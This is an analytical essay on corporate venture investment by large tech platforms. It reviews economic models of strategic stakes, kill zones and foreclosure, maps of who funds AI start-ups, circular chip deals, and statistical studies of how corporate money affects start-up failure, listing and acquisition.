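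Suppose a start-up will be worth $100 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its chance of success is 50%, which rises to 70% if the investor puts in work that costs the investor $5 million. The investor owns 30%, so success brings it $30 million, plus any gain or minus any loss in its main business.

| Investor | Effect of the start-up's success on its main business | Expected gain from helping | Does it help, at a cost of $5m? |
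|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fund | None | $6m | Yes |
| Corporation, start-up is a complement | +$20m | $10m | Yes |
| Corporation, start-up is a mild substitute | −$10m | $4m | No |
| Corporation, start-up is a strong substitute | −$60m | −$6m | No, and it would prefer failure |

Hellmann predicts that the maker of a complement will take the corporation's money and that the maker of a mild substitute will prefer an independent fund. With a strong substitute, the best arrangement is for the independent fund to lead and the corporation to invest as a passive partner. The entrepreneur does better with a complement or a strong substitute than with a mild one. Masulis and Nahata (2007), in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, explain this through bargaining. A corporation that faces a serious threat badly wants to see the technology or influence its development, so the entrepreneur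 can charge it a higher price.

They also note that a competing investor could do damage by opposing a promising product that competes with its own, using what it learns to build a copy, or blocking a good takeover offer from one of its competitors. In 2002, CCBN, an internet company that handled investor communications, accused its largest investor, Thomson Financial, of using confidential information from board meetings to compete with it. The accusation comes from CCBN's own announcement, but it describes the same conflict as the model.

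The usual reply is that founders know about this danger and can protect themselves by giving a competitor a smaller stake and fewer board seats, and keeping more seats for themselves. Masulis and Nahata suggest why founders might still want the money. They may be in a race to reach the market and have no other good offer, and a famous investor may reassure customers. A higher share price also means less dilution.

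A weakness of the model is that both sides know from the start whether the start-up will help or hurt the corporation. Young companies change their products, and one that complements the corporation's business today may later compete with it, which is one reason Masulis and Nahata expect founders to be wary of corporate investors in early rounds. Arping and Falconieri (2009) argue in *Strategic versus Financial Investors* that a corporation that wants the start-up's product for its own business finds it hard to threaten to stop a failing project, so the entrepreneur has less to fear from performing badly. If they are right, corporate investors may be too patient even when nobody's interests conflict.

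### A stake that keeps an ally out of the market

In Mathews (2006), *Strategic alliances, equity stakes, and entry deterrence*, a large, established firm threatens a start-up, rather than the other way around. The two form an alliance that makes both more efficient, but they have to share knowledge to work together, and that knowledge makes it easier and more tempting for the established firm to enter the start-up's market.

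Suppose the start-up earns $100 million while it has the market to itself. If its ally enters, the ally earns $15 million and the start-up's profit drops to $40 million. An ally with no shares would enter, but one that owns a portion *s* of the start-up would lose *s* × $60 million on its shares by entering, so it stays out once it holds more than 25%. Staying out raises the two firms' combined profit from $55 million to $100 million, and they can divide the gain. A promise not to compete might have the same effect, but it would be harder to enforce and could break competition law.

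Founders who sell such a stake keep less of the profit from whatever they invent next, so they may work less hard on it. Mathews finds that the start-up is sometimes better off keeping its shares and letting the ally enter its market.

Whether customers gain depends on what would have happened without the stake. If the alliance would have gone ahead anyway, the stake has removed a competitor. If the start-up would have refused to share its knowledge without the protection of a stake, customers would have lost the benefits of the alliance. Wang, who tests theories of this kind statistically on start-ups, groups Hellmann and Mathews together because both predict softer competition when the two businesses are substitutes. But in Mathews's model the stake protects the start-up from its investor, which is nearly the reverse of what Lemley and Wansley fear. A test that found less competition after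 an investment would not distinguish Mathews's account from theirs unless it also recorded which firm had held back.

### Paying an outside team to win a race

*Organization and Financing of Innovation* (Fulghieri and Sevilir, 2009) models a start-up that does not threaten its investor. Two large companies race to develop the same kind of product, and each works with its own research team, which has no money. The team is better at research than the company, but only the company can turn an invention into a product. If only one company succeeds, it earns the full monopoly profit, and if both succeed, competition leaves each with less. The company and its team cannot write a contract for an invention before it exists, so they bargain over its price afterwards.

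If the company buys the team, it keeps the whole profit, but the researchers gain nothing from an invention, so they make no special effort. If it leaves the team independent, the team gets half the profit and works hard for it.

Suppose there is no rival, the product is worth $100 million, the team is 1.5 times as productive as the company, and the paper's cost parameter is 4. If the company buys the team, it has a 25% chance of success and expects $12.5 million after the cost of its own research effort. If the team stays independent, the chance of success is 41%, and the company expects $17.2 million even though it gets only half the profit. A company with no rival would do better to buy if the team were less than about 1.22 times as productive as the company.

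Competition strengthens the case for leaving a team independent, because when the team works harder, the rival is less likely to be the only one to succeed and so spends less on research. This effect matters more when the two companies' products are more alike. With enough competition, a company can do better by leaving even a team below the 1.22 threshold independent.

Venture investors can help pay for the research, but if the team sells shares to them, it keeps less of the reward and works less hard. With no rival, the company in the example saves money by letting the team sell 22% of its shares to outsiders. As competition increases, the company puts in more of its own money so that the team can keep more of its shares. Under very strong competition, the company pays for all of the research.

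The shares themselves have almost no effect in this model. Suppose the company owns 20% of the team, and an invention is worth 100. If they split the gain equally, the company pays a fee of 62.5 and gets 12.5 back as a shareholder, so each side ends up with 50. Without the stake, the fee would be 50, and each side would still end up with 50. The company's investment helps only because the team doesn't have to sell shares to someone else.

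Fulghieri and Sevilir point out that their main prediction reverses if an independent venture fund contributes more to success than the research team does. Companies would then want more independent money as competition increased. Fulghieri and Sevilir also expect start-ups with corporate money to be more likely to be bought by their investor, which fits poorly with the OECD's finding that other firms usually buy them. A more basic objection is that the model assumes the team cannot sell the product itself. This is reasonable for a small biotechnology firm that needs a drug company to run trials, but much less so for a software start-up that could reach customers directly. The assumption also excludes start-ups that might grow to challenge their investors.

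### The kill zone

Venture investors sometimes speak of a "kill zone" around the largest platforms, in which start-ups cannot raise money because the platform will quickly buy any serious competitor. Economists found this puzzling, because a rich buyer should encourage people to start companies. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) explains how the prospect of a purchase could discourage them instead.

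In one model, an established platform has all the customers and app developers when a new platform with better technology arrives. Customers use only one platform at a time, face a switching cost, and prefer the platform with more apps. Developers can serve both but must pay to adapt their apps to the new one. If the platforms merge, the combined company adopts the better technology and makes every app work on it at no cost to the developers.

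Suppose it costs a developer $50,000 to adapt an app for a new platform, and the adapted app would earn $20,000 a year from that platform's customers until a merger. If the developer expects the authorities to approve a merger after one year, adapting the app loses $30,000. If it expects approval to take four years, adapting makes $30,000. So when mergers are quick and easy, developers wait. Customers then see few apps on the new platform and stay with their current one.

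When developers wait to adapt to a start-up's technology, the start-up can't ask as high a price, because the least it will accept is what it could earn alone. Suppose it would be worth $200 million on its own if developers adapted, but only $20 million if they waited. An incumbent with a strong bargaining position can then buy it for little more than $20 million. If the technology cost $50 million to build, no investor would have funded it.

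The effect of easier mergers on entry depends on bargaining power. If the start-up can make the incumbent pay for the gains from merging, easier mergers may encourage entry, as the traditional argument holds. Kamepalli and colleagues find that easier mergers discourage entry when the incumbent's bargaining power is high enough. They expect it usually to be high, since a large company can raise money more cheaply, may be able to copy the technology, and can survive a failed negotiation. Under the extreme assumption of instant approval, the start-up gets nothing regardless of bargaining power, because customers have had no reason to leave the incumbent.

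Blocking mergers would not always be better, though. While the platforms remain separate, only some customers get the better technology, and people spend money on switching and adapting that a merger would have saved them. In Kamepalli and colleagues' numerical examples, strict merger rules work best when the incumbent has strong bargaining power, and lenient rules work best when it does not. They prefer making platforms interoperable, so that a new one can use the incumbent's apps and connections from the start.

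The traditional objection remains serious, because a founder may be happy to sell for far more than the company cost to build. The information technology think tank ITIF makes a related argument in *Monopoly Myths*, that a large buyer can put a small firm's product in front of many more customers much sooner. Another objection is that the start-up could pay developers to adapt. Kamepalli and colleagues reply that the incumbent could pay developers more to stay, and that customers would no longer treat a developer's choice as a sign of quality. The start-up might also promise never to sell, perhaps by giving its founder special voting shares, but such a promise is hard to believe when a sale would make the founder richer.

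The effect arises only if adaptation is costly for developers. It is weaker where customers use several platforms at once, as many riders do with ride-hailing apps, so the model fits social networks better than transport.

This theory is about buying whole companies, and a minority stake would not always have the same effect. A stake might lead developers to expect a takeover, and so to wait. Masulis and Nahata add that an investor's stake gives it an advantage in later takeover talks and can make the start-up less attractive to other buyers, which would lower the price further. But without a takeover, the two platforms stay separate, and developers who want to reach the new customers still have to adapt.

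### Exclusive supply

Foreclosure means denying rivals the supplies or customers they need to compete. An investor could foreclose its rivals by persuading a start-up to sell only to it or to charge everyone else more.

Suppose a robotaxi developer supplies two ride-hailing companies, A and B. It makes $10 million a year in profit from selling to B. If it stopped supplying B, some of B's riders would move to A, and A would earn $6 million more.

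- **A owns the whole developer.** Cutting off B would cost $10 million and gain $6 million, so A keeps supplying it.
- **A owns 20% and has no control.** The developer's other shareholders would want at least $10 million a year to give up B's business, and A would not pay that to gain $6 million.
- **A owns 20% and controls the developer.** A bears only $2 million of the loss and keeps all $6 million of the gain, so it cuts off B.

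The danger is therefore greatest when an investor has a small share of the profits and a large share of the control. Venture contracts can create this combination, for example through a veto over new customers. Shelegia and Spiegel cite several theoretical papers in which stakes between suppliers and their customers lead to foreclosure, in some cases without any control. Passive stakes can also affect prices without foreclosure. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* (Hunold and Stahl, 2016) finds that consumer prices can rise when competing companies buy passive stakes in their supplier. A ride-hailing company that owned part of a robotaxi developer would earn something each time a rival bought from the developer, so it would have less reason to win the rival's customers.

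An investor can also pay for exclusivity. In the substitutes example, each firm earned 900 when both competed, and a firm alone in the market would earn 2,025. If both depended on one component, one firm would pay up to 1,125 to be its only customer, while the other would pay no more than 900 to keep its access. The supplier would therefore accept the exclusive deal, and the price would rise from 40 to 55. This works only if the component has no good alternative. If a ride-hailing company signed an exclusive deal with one of ten similar robotaxi developers, its competitors could still use the other nine.

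The best-known objection comes from economists associated with the University of Chicago, who argue that a monopolist of one component gains from competition in the other. In the complements example without a stake, firm 1 earned 1,111 when a single firm sold the software at 33.3. If many firms competed to sell the software, its price would fall to its cost of zero. Firm 1 could then charge 50 for the car, sell 50 of them and earn 2,500, as much as a company that owned both parts could make. It would have nothing to gain by taking over the software market, and it would do better to fund several software start-ups than to tie itself to one. This "one monopoly profit" argument gives a harmless explanation for much of platforms' ecosystem investment.

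Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025), in *Google's hidden empire*, think competition authorities have relied on this reasoning too much. They quote five conditions that economists at America's Federal Trade Commission set out after the agency approved Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick in 2007. For a company to extend its power from market A to market B by selling the two products as a bundle, it must:

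1. have substantial power in A;
2. be able to commit itself to the bundle;
3. face large economies of scale in B, so that lost sales drive competitors out;
4. sell two products that are not strong complements, or the one-monopoly-profit argument applies;
5. face no easy entry into A by the firms that sell B.

The authorities concluded that Google was unlikely to use DoubleClick against its competitors. Google later merged DoubleClick's services with its own advertising exchange and favoured its own products, and American courts have since found that Google unlawfully maintained monopoly power. This outcome counts heavily against the authorities' forecast. The arithmetic of the complements example still holds under its assumptions, but those assumptions fitted DoubleClick badly. DoubleClick sold a complement to Google's advertising, but it was also starting its own advertising exchange and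 so might have become a competitor. A monopolist may give up some profit today to prevent that. The argument also requires the monopolist to be able to raise its own price, which is difficult for a platform that gives its main service away.

### Predictions to test

| Model | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake in a rival | The investor competes less hard and prices rise | Prices and market shares stay the same |
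| Passive stake in a complement | The investor lowers its price and the combined price falls | The combined price rises |
| Hellmann | Corporations that a start-up threatens get fewer board seats, seldom lead, and pay more for their shares | Competing and complementary investors get the same terms |
| Mathews | Stakes accompany alliances that share know-how, and the investor stays out of the start-up's market | Investors enter that market as often as other firms do |
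| Fulghieri and Sevilir | Corporate funding rises as competition to innovate increases, and the funded teams innovate more | Corporate funding is highest where competition is weak |
| Kamepalli and colleagues | Easier takeovers reduce funding for start-ups close to a strong platform | Funding rises after a takeover nearby |
| Exclusive supply | Rivals lose access to a scarce input, or pay more for it | The start-up sells to the investor's rivals on normal terms |

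## Maps of who funds whom

To test these predictions, researchers need to know which start-ups the platforms have invested in. No public register lists them, so researchers compile their own lists. Most use Crunchbase or PitchBook, which collect funding announcements and sell access to the records, and some use news reports. They then count the deals or draw them as a network, with a dot for each company and a line for each tie.

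### Investors that share AI start-ups

Rikap's report for Common Wealth starts with the AI companies in Crunchbase that received funding between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and February 2024. She took the top five investors in each company and counted how many companies each pair of investors shared. She then kept the 150 investors that shared companies with others most often.

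The number of start-ups two investors share is a poor measure of how close they are, because two busy investors will share some by chance. Rikap therefore used a chi-square measure, which compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 start-ups, and one investor has backed 100 of them and another has backed 50. By chance they would share about five. If they share 15, the standard chi-square score is the excess squared divided by the expected number, or 10² ÷ 5 = 20. If the first investor had backed only 20 start-ups, the expected overlap would be one, and an overlap of three would score 4. Both overlaps are three times the expected number, but the pair with the bigger investor scores five times as high. Rikap acknowledges that the measure favours links to the best-connected investors, so the map gives companies like Google some extra prominence.

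She then sorted the investors into clusters with the Louvain method. Each investor starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm moves it to a neighbour's cluster if that raises a score called modularity. When no move raises the score, the algorithm treats each cluster as a single investor and repeats the process. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share that would fall there if the links were random. For example, if two groups of three investors are each fully linked and a single link joins the groups, six of the seven links (86%) fall inside a group, compared with 50% expected at random, so modularity is 0.36. Putting all six investors in one cluster would score zero, because every link would also fall inside it at random.

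Google ranked third by number of AI companies backed, behind Techstars and Y Combinator, which make small investments in very young companies. Microsoft ranked tenth, and most of the investors between it and Google were ordinary venture firms such as Sequoia. The clusters also invested in different fields. Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia mostly backed general-purpose machine learning, Google and Amazon leaned towards education and blockchain, and Samsung leaned towards semiconductors.

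The funding data are good evidence that Google has a stake in many AI start-ups, and perhaps an inside view of them, but much weaker evidence that it controls them. Rikap finds a tech giant in nearly every cluster, but also seems to count Samsung, SAP, Tencent, Intel and Nvidia as giants, which makes it easier to find one in each cluster.

Investors also commonly share start-ups. *Understanding Venture Capital Syndication in Information Technology Sectors* (2026), which uses PitchBook records of American deals up to 2024, reports that several investors took part in 70% of software deals and 68% of hardware deals. The chi-square measure adjusts for how many deals each investor makes, but two investors may also overlap because both prefer Californian companies of a certain size.

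Rikap points out that most of the start-ups apply AI and do not develop large models that would compete with the platforms. This is consistent with platforms steering start-ups away from the platforms' own markets, but the pattern would probably have appeared anyway, because large models are very expensive to train and in most industries far more companies use a new technology than supply it.

Common Wealth also reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, or about $18 billion. This figure doesn't come from the map. Three promises, totalling $16 billion, probably make up most of it: $10 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI, and $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google to Anthropic. If so, the figure mostly reflects how two AI developers paid for their computing, and is little evidence about the hundreds of smaller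 companies on the map.

### Google's 5,899 investments

Blankertz and colleagues have the largest count of Big Tech's investments. Using PitchBook's records for the five Big Tech companies and their subsidiaries, they found that Google had bought, backed or supported about 6,000 firms, of which it acquired over 250. Google made 5,899 investments, and the other four companies together made 3,657.

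| Company | Investments recorded up to 2024 | How the yearly number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5,899 | 20 in 2010, a peak of 743 in 2022, over 600 a year since |
| Microsoft | 2,246 | About 186 a year in 2014–2016, then between 90 and 164 |
| Amazon | 1,096 | 12 in 2014, 227 in 2024 |
| Meta | 267 | Under 50 in every year from 2014 |
| Apple | 48 | Under 50 in every year from 2014 |

PitchBook's definition of an investment is a problem because it includes grants and places on accelerators, which are short programmes that give start-ups some mix of money, office space and advice, often but not always in exchange for shares. One accelerator scheme, Google for Startups, accounted for 57.8% of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024, and many of the firms it helps give up no shares. The list of Google entities also includes its charity, Google.org, and a fund for news publishers. A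 newspaper with a Google grant would therefore count the same as a start-up in which Google Ventures had led a $50 million round.

If Google for Startups made its average share of Google's deals in 2022, excluding it cuts the peak of 743 to about 310. That would still be more than Amazon's 227 in 2024, which includes Amazon's own start-up programmes. So Google is probably the most active investor of the five, but by a much smaller margin than in the full count. Wang's count of 120 minority investments by Google Ventures alone in 2021 is a better guide to how many sizeable stakes Google buys. Blankertz and colleagues also checked Bloomberg, which mostly covers larger companies. In its data, Google Ventures was the world's eighth most active investor in the first half of 2025, with 46 deals, and no other tech company was in the top ten.

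They concede that many of the deals have no readily available breakdown by type of investment. They also argue that their count is too low in one respect, because it omits start-ups that received only free Google cloud credits. They describe the total as a lower bound on the number of start-ups that depend directly on Google's support. This claim goes too far, since a start-up can also collect credits from Amazon and Microsoft.

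Google's acquisitions fell from 39 in 2014 to 3 in 2024 while its investments rose sharply, and Blankertz and colleagues describe this as a shift to a strategy that attracts less attention from regulators. This explanation is less convincing because acquisitions fell at all five Big Tech companies, to between zero and five each in 2024, yet Meta and Apple did not start buying stakes instead. A common cause, such as closer antitrust scrutiny, may explain the fall in acquisitions, while the rise in investments seems particular to Google and Amazon. A place on a Google for Startups course also seems a poor substitute for buying the company.

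Counting deals also hides their size. In March 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company. That would count as one deal, though the price is about twelve times what Alphabet spent on its four majority acquisitions in 2021 combined.

Official figures do not fill the gap. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission published a study of deals that the five companies made between 2010 and 2019 and did not have to report. It counted 819 but left out 160 financial investments and about 50 deals worth less than $1 million, the kinds of deals that fill the PitchBook list.

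### Shared papers, unshared patents

Rikap and Lundvall map research partners, using scientific papers up to 2019 and patents up to 2017. They compare how often Google, Amazon and Microsoft co-author papers with outsiders to how often they share ownership of a patent.

| Company | Papers | Written with outside partners | Patents | Co-owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 824 | 87.3% | 10,063 | 0.1% |
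| Microsoft | 17,405 | 78.3% | 76,109 | 0.2% |
| Google | 6,447 | 82.3% | 25,538 | 0.3% |

Microsoft had written papers with more than 4,000 organisations, but it shared only 150 patents with other companies and 11 with universities. Google had written papers with almost 2,400 organisations and shared three patents with universities, all with Stanford. Rikap and Lundvall also divide the first percentage by the second to measure how lopsided the relationship is, and give Amazon an index of 87,257. They mixed up percentages and fractions, and the correct figure is about 675, which is still a very large gap.

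This gap is their main evidence for knowledge predation. But if writing papers together without sharing patents is a sign of predation, then Google and Microsoft are preying on each other, since each is among the other's ten most frequent co-authors. Amazon's top ten includes Microsoft, Google and IBM.

A more ordinary explanation is that companies avoid co-owning patents with anyone. Under American law, each co-owner can normally use and license the invention without asking the others or sharing the income, so a joint patent is worth much less to a company than one it owns alone. Research contracts usually give the patent to one side and a licence or payment to the other. A university could benefit from such a contract without appearing as a co-owner. It could also patent its own part of the work, which this method would miss.

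The papers and patents may not concern the same research. To show appropriation, someone would have to find papers written with a university, trace the patents that came out of them, and see who was named as the owner. Without that evidence, a comparison with an older company that has large laboratories, such as IBM or Siemens, would help, but Rikap and Lundvall include no such company. If it wrote most of its papers with outsiders and co-owned 5% of its patents, the figures for Big Tech would look suspicious, but if it co-owned only 0.2%, they would look like ordinary company practice.

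The evidence also has little to do with venture capital. Each company's ten most frequent co-authors are universities and other large tech companies, not start-ups.

### A map of the AI industry in 2026

The newest map, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), covers supplies, partnerships and ownership as well as investment. The researchers began with 36 developers of AI models and searched Google for news of their deals in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract from about 13,000 documents who was supplying, funding or working with whom. After merging different names for the same company and dropping those that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. They checked 50 records by hand, confirming 45, finding one with the wrong status, and failing to check the sources of the other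 four. The ties in the data are therefore mostly real, but this check cannot detect missing ties.

In the investment network for the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI have the most ties. Microsoft and Amazon are in the top ten, but Google is not. These results differ from the PitchBook count because the two measure different things. Cen and colleagues count money received as well as money invested, which is why Anthropic ranks so high. Their search also began with AI developers, and the press rarely reports it when a tiny company joins a Google programme.

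The map reflects news coverage more than deals. It counts a tie once for each month in which the tie is reported. Microsoft and OpenAI therefore have an investment tie in all 48 months, although Microsoft did not make 48 separate investments. A $500 million investment reported in only one month would count once.

Cen and colleagues measure how concentrated each kind of tie is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would be just as concentrated. Four companies with 25% each score 0.25, which gives 4. Investment among companies is as concentrated as if 83 equal companies shared it, compared with about 28 for ties involving AI models and 18 for chips and computing. Investment is therefore the least concentrated of the three, which fits the argument that platforms get their power more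 from infrastructure than from shareholdings. Meta and Amazon, for example, have long-running ties to Nvidia that consist of buying chips, with no investment involved.

On the same index, the number of equal companies has risen over time, which means that ties are spread more widely. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, because the top tenth of companies has a growing share of the ties. Both can happen at once. When hundreds of small companies with one or two ties each join the network, the top tenth contains more companies and so has a bigger share, even if the share of the biggest five is falling. The number of equal companies is probably the more useful measure for anyone worried about a handful of platforms.

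They also sort the network into groups with the Louvain method. One group contains OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and another contains Anthropic, Amazon and Salesforce. Google is in a third, although it had ties to Anthropic in 44 of the 48 months. Louvain puts each company in only one group, so a start-up that has kept two platforms as backers (multi-homing) will look as if it belongs to one of them. This matters for Rikap's map too, because multi-homing is the main thing that would protect a start-up from control.

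The chip manufacturer TSMC is at the top of a ranking of suppliers and customers. Uber is near the bottom, alongside American government agencies, because it mostly buys AI from others.

### Circular deals

Many of the largest ties in 2026 run in both directions. Chipmakers now invest in their customers, as cloud companies do, and the press calls these arrangements circular deals. Nvidia promised £2 billion to British AI start-ups in 2025, including at least £500 million for Nscale, which builds data centres and will presumably spend some of the money on Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also supplies CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power. The German broadcaster DW reports that Nvidia has invested in both companies and rents computing power from them.

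Estimates of how common circular deals are depend on the definition. Veritas Investment Research, a stock-research firm, told the business news site Quartz that it had found 80 to 100 circular deals involving Nvidia beyond the well-known ones. If the definition includes every supplier that owns shares in a customer, the number will be high in every industry where suppliers help customers pay.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, will supply OpenAI with chips that draw six gigawatts of power, and OpenAI may receive up to 10% of AMD, according to Quartz. The shares work like a discount. If a chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips and gives the customer $10 billion of its own shares, the customer has in effect paid $90 billion. A map would show an ownership tie between a giant and a start-up, but here the start-up would own part of the giant, presumably because it had the bargaining power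 to ask for a stake.

Longer loops are easy to draw but hard to interpret. Cen and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in April 2024. G42 was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud. The four ties are real, but there is no evidence that the same money passed through them and back to Microsoft. The press was already reporting G42's part in MGX a month before Microsoft invested, and $1.5 billion could pay for less than 1% of those services.

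The sums in these loops are also often provisional. In February 2026, some outlets were still discussing a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which Nvidia's chief executive said was "never a commitment". Others reported that a deal for about $20 billion was close. A map built from news reports would show a tie between the two companies in either case.

Circular deals tie companies together, but they also give the start-up some power over its investor. Suppose a chipmaker owns $2 billion of shares in a cloud start-up that buys $3 billion of its chips a year. If the start-up gets into trouble, the chipmaker would lose its sales, as any supplier would, and also the value of its shares. It therefore has a strong reason to put in more money or accept late payment, and the start-up's managers will know that when they negotiate.

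## Statistical studies of start-ups that take corporate money

To find out whether corporate money helps or harms start-ups, economists have compared those that took it with others that did not. The main difficulty is that corporations choose unusual start-ups, so the two groups would probably have fared differently even without the money.

*Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) studies American companies that raised venture capital and later went public. Those with a corporate investor had first raised venture capital at an average age of two years, compared with five for those backed only by independent funds. The corporate-backed companies also spent more on research and were less profitable. The OECD finds that corporations favour start-ups with large and highly cited patent portfolios, especially when the start-up is in another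 country or industry, where the investor knows less. According to Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, companies set up venture funds after their own research has deteriorated and close them once it recovers. They pick start-ups that work on similar technology but have knowledge the investing company lacks.

A simple comparison of backed and unbacked start-ups can therefore mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 start-ups, 200 are strong and have a 30% chance of listing, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. A corporation with good judgement backs 80 strong ones and 20 weak ones, and its money does not change their chances. About 25% of the start-ups it backed will list, compared with about 8% of the rest. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that corporate money triples the chance of a listing.

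One of several ways researchers deal with this problem is to match each corporate-backed start-up with one that is similar in traits such as age, size and industry but took money only from independent funds. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, so the start-ups may still differ in other ways, such as the talent of their founders.

An instrumental variable is an outside factor that affects a start-up's performance only by affecting whether it gets corporate money. Researchers use only the differences in funding that this factor causes, so investors' choice of better start-ups doesn't bias the results. The method's weak point is that nobody can fully prove the factor has no other influence on performance.

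### Failure and listing

Wang's instrument is the money that the corporate parent earns in unrelated businesses. If a company makes both medical scanners and films, for example, a hit film leaves its venture fund with more to spend on medical start-ups, for reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. Wang excluded cash flow from the parent's businesses in the start-up's industry, then removed any movement in the remaining cash flow that matched the industry's ups and downs. She multiplied the result by the chance that the fund would back the start-up, which she predicted from the fund's earlier deals, so a hit film counts for more if the start-up is the kind the fund usually backs.

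She began with 62,065 start-ups that raised money between 1982 and 2023. The main tests use far fewer, because only 395 of her 1,941 corporate funds had a parent company with the necessary accounts, and because she kept only start-ups first funded by 2012, to allow ten years for an outcome. The tests also seem to leave out start-ups that are still private. The average chances of failing (26%), going public (14%) and being sold to another company (60%) add up to 100%, although about 30% of the start-ups in her table of outcomes had done none of these.

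The table below gives the estimated change in each outcome, in percentage points, when the chance of receiving corporate money rises by one percentage point. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so chance could easily explain them.

| Start-ups | Fails | Lists | Sells to any company | Sells to the investor's parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.73 | +2.87 | −1.14* | +0.44 |
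| Money came before Series A | +10.8 | −10.9 | +0.10* | +0.41 |
| Money came in Series A to C | +2.03* | −1.51* | −0.53* | +0.35 |
| Money came after Series C | −1.22* | +11.5 | −10.3 | +0.19 |
| Investor among the most active in the industry | −1.51 | +2.30 | −0.79* | +0.31 |
| Investor less active | −2.56 | +4.41 | −1.84 | +0.45* |

On average, corporate money lowered a start-up's chance of failure and raised its chance of listing, but the results varied by stage. Start-ups that took corporate money before Series A failed more often and listed less often, while those that took it after Series C listed more often and were acquired less often. About 65% of corporate deals came in Series A to C, where Wang finds no clear effect on either failure or listing. The favourable average therefore describes mature start-ups better than typical ones.

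The estimated effects are too large to be believable as they stand. If each one-point increase in the probability of corporate money raised the chance of listing by 2.87 points, going from 0% to 100% would raise it by 287 points, which is impossible. Wang avoids this problem by describing very small changes. The average chance that a given fund backs a given start-up in a given year is only 0.6%, and raising that by 1% of its value raises the chance of listing by about 0.1%. Her ordinary regression, which doesn't correct for selection, gives more plausible differences, with corporate-backed start-ups 10 points more likely to list and 7 points less likely to fail.

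Part of the trouble may come from how Wang built the instrument. She added a constant to both of its parts so that neither could be negative. Suppose the constant added to the cash flow is 10, and the parent has an average year with no unusual cash flow. A start-up with a 2% predicted chance of investment then scores 0.2, and one with a 1% chance scores 0.1. That gap comes entirely from the type of start-up, not from the parent's finances. Wang's regressions control for many of the characteristics behind the prediction, such as patents and past funding, but not for the prediction itself. Some of the selection problem may therefore remain.

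Two checks support using unrelated cash flow as the instrument. It does not predict total investment in the start-up's industry, as it would if it reflected a general boom, and it predicts corporate investment strongly enough to pass the standard test. The direction of Wang's results is more reliable than their size.

Wang also tests whether start-ups benefit from the money itself or from the corporation's other support. When she holds constant the total amount each start-up raised that year, the effect on failure disappears, and the effect on listing shrinks from 2.87 to 0.99 but remains significant. She concludes that the cash keeps weak start-ups alive and that the corporation's other help gets strong ones listed. But this test uses about 45,000 observations, down from about 141,000 in the original, so some of the change may come from the different set of start-ups.

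### Early money and dominant investors

The early-stage result matters most to the dispute about platforms. An early investor usually gets a larger share of the company and has more time to influence its plans. Wang reasons that if corporations were only fitting young start-ups into their own business, more of the start-ups should survive. Since more of them fail, she infers that the investors were weakening potential competitors.

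A less sinister explanation is that a corporate backer has seen a start-up's accounts, so if it declines to invest again, other investors may assume the start-up is in trouble and stay away. The start-up could then fail even though the corporation meant it no harm.

The rise in failures is also less certain than the fall in listings. When Wang allowed five years for an outcome instead of ten, the estimate for failures dropped from 10.8 to 4.3 and was no longer significant at the 5% level, while the estimate for listings moved only from −10.9 to −8.5. In the ten-year test, the instrument also poorly predicts which very young start-ups receive corporate money. The link between early corporate money and fewer listings is therefore fairly credible, but Wang's inference about competition depends on the rise in failures. Kim and Park (2017), in *Two Faces of Early Corporate Venture Capital Funding*,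 also found fewer listings among start-ups with early corporate money, in a much smaller sample of 473.

Wang counts an investor as dominant if it ranks in the top 10% of corporate investors by number of deals in the start-up's industry over the previous five years. Money from these investors raised the chance of listing by about half as much as money from other corporate investors. This definition measures how often a company invests rather than its share of the market in which the start-up sells, so a company could be dominant in medical software without selling any. Statistical studies of whole markets come closer to measuring the power that worries competition authorities.

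### Who buys the start-up

Corporate investors often ask for rights that would help them buy the start-up later. In a survey by Ilya Strebulaev and Amanda Wang, which Daisy Wang cites, about half of the corporate fund managers required start-ups to tell them about any takeover bid. Another 12% required a right of first refusal, which lets the investor step in before the start-up accepts someone else's offer. Such a right could deter other bidders, because few companies want to spend months negotiating a purchase that the investor can take from them.

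Founders seem to charge for these rights. When a corporation is the only investor in a deal, it invests at a valuation about 13% higher than other investors do at the same stage. Compared with other deals in the same round of the same start-up, the premium is about 5%. Hellmann's model predicts such a premium when the start-up threatens the investor, but Wang's figures do not separate threatening start-ups from helpful ones.

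Corporate investors seldom buy the start-ups they back. Wang finds that the investor's parent company eventually bought the start-up in 3.03% of the cases where its fund had invested. That is about 25 times the rate for all pairings of a fund with a start-up in its field, invested or not, which is 0.12%. The comparison is subject to selection bias, because companies tend to invest in start-ups they might have wanted to buy anyway.

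Benson and Ziedonis (2010), in *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies*, found that among the start-ups that 61 leading corporate investors bought between 1987 and 2003, one in five had already received money from its buyer. This figure looks very different from the previous one, but both can be right. Suppose a company backs 300 start-ups and buys nine of them, or 3%, and also buys 36 start-ups that it never backed. Nine of its 45 purchases, or 20%, then come from its own portfolio. A stake is therefore a poor predictor that the investor will buy a particular start-up, but the investor's portfolio is a useful source of purchases.

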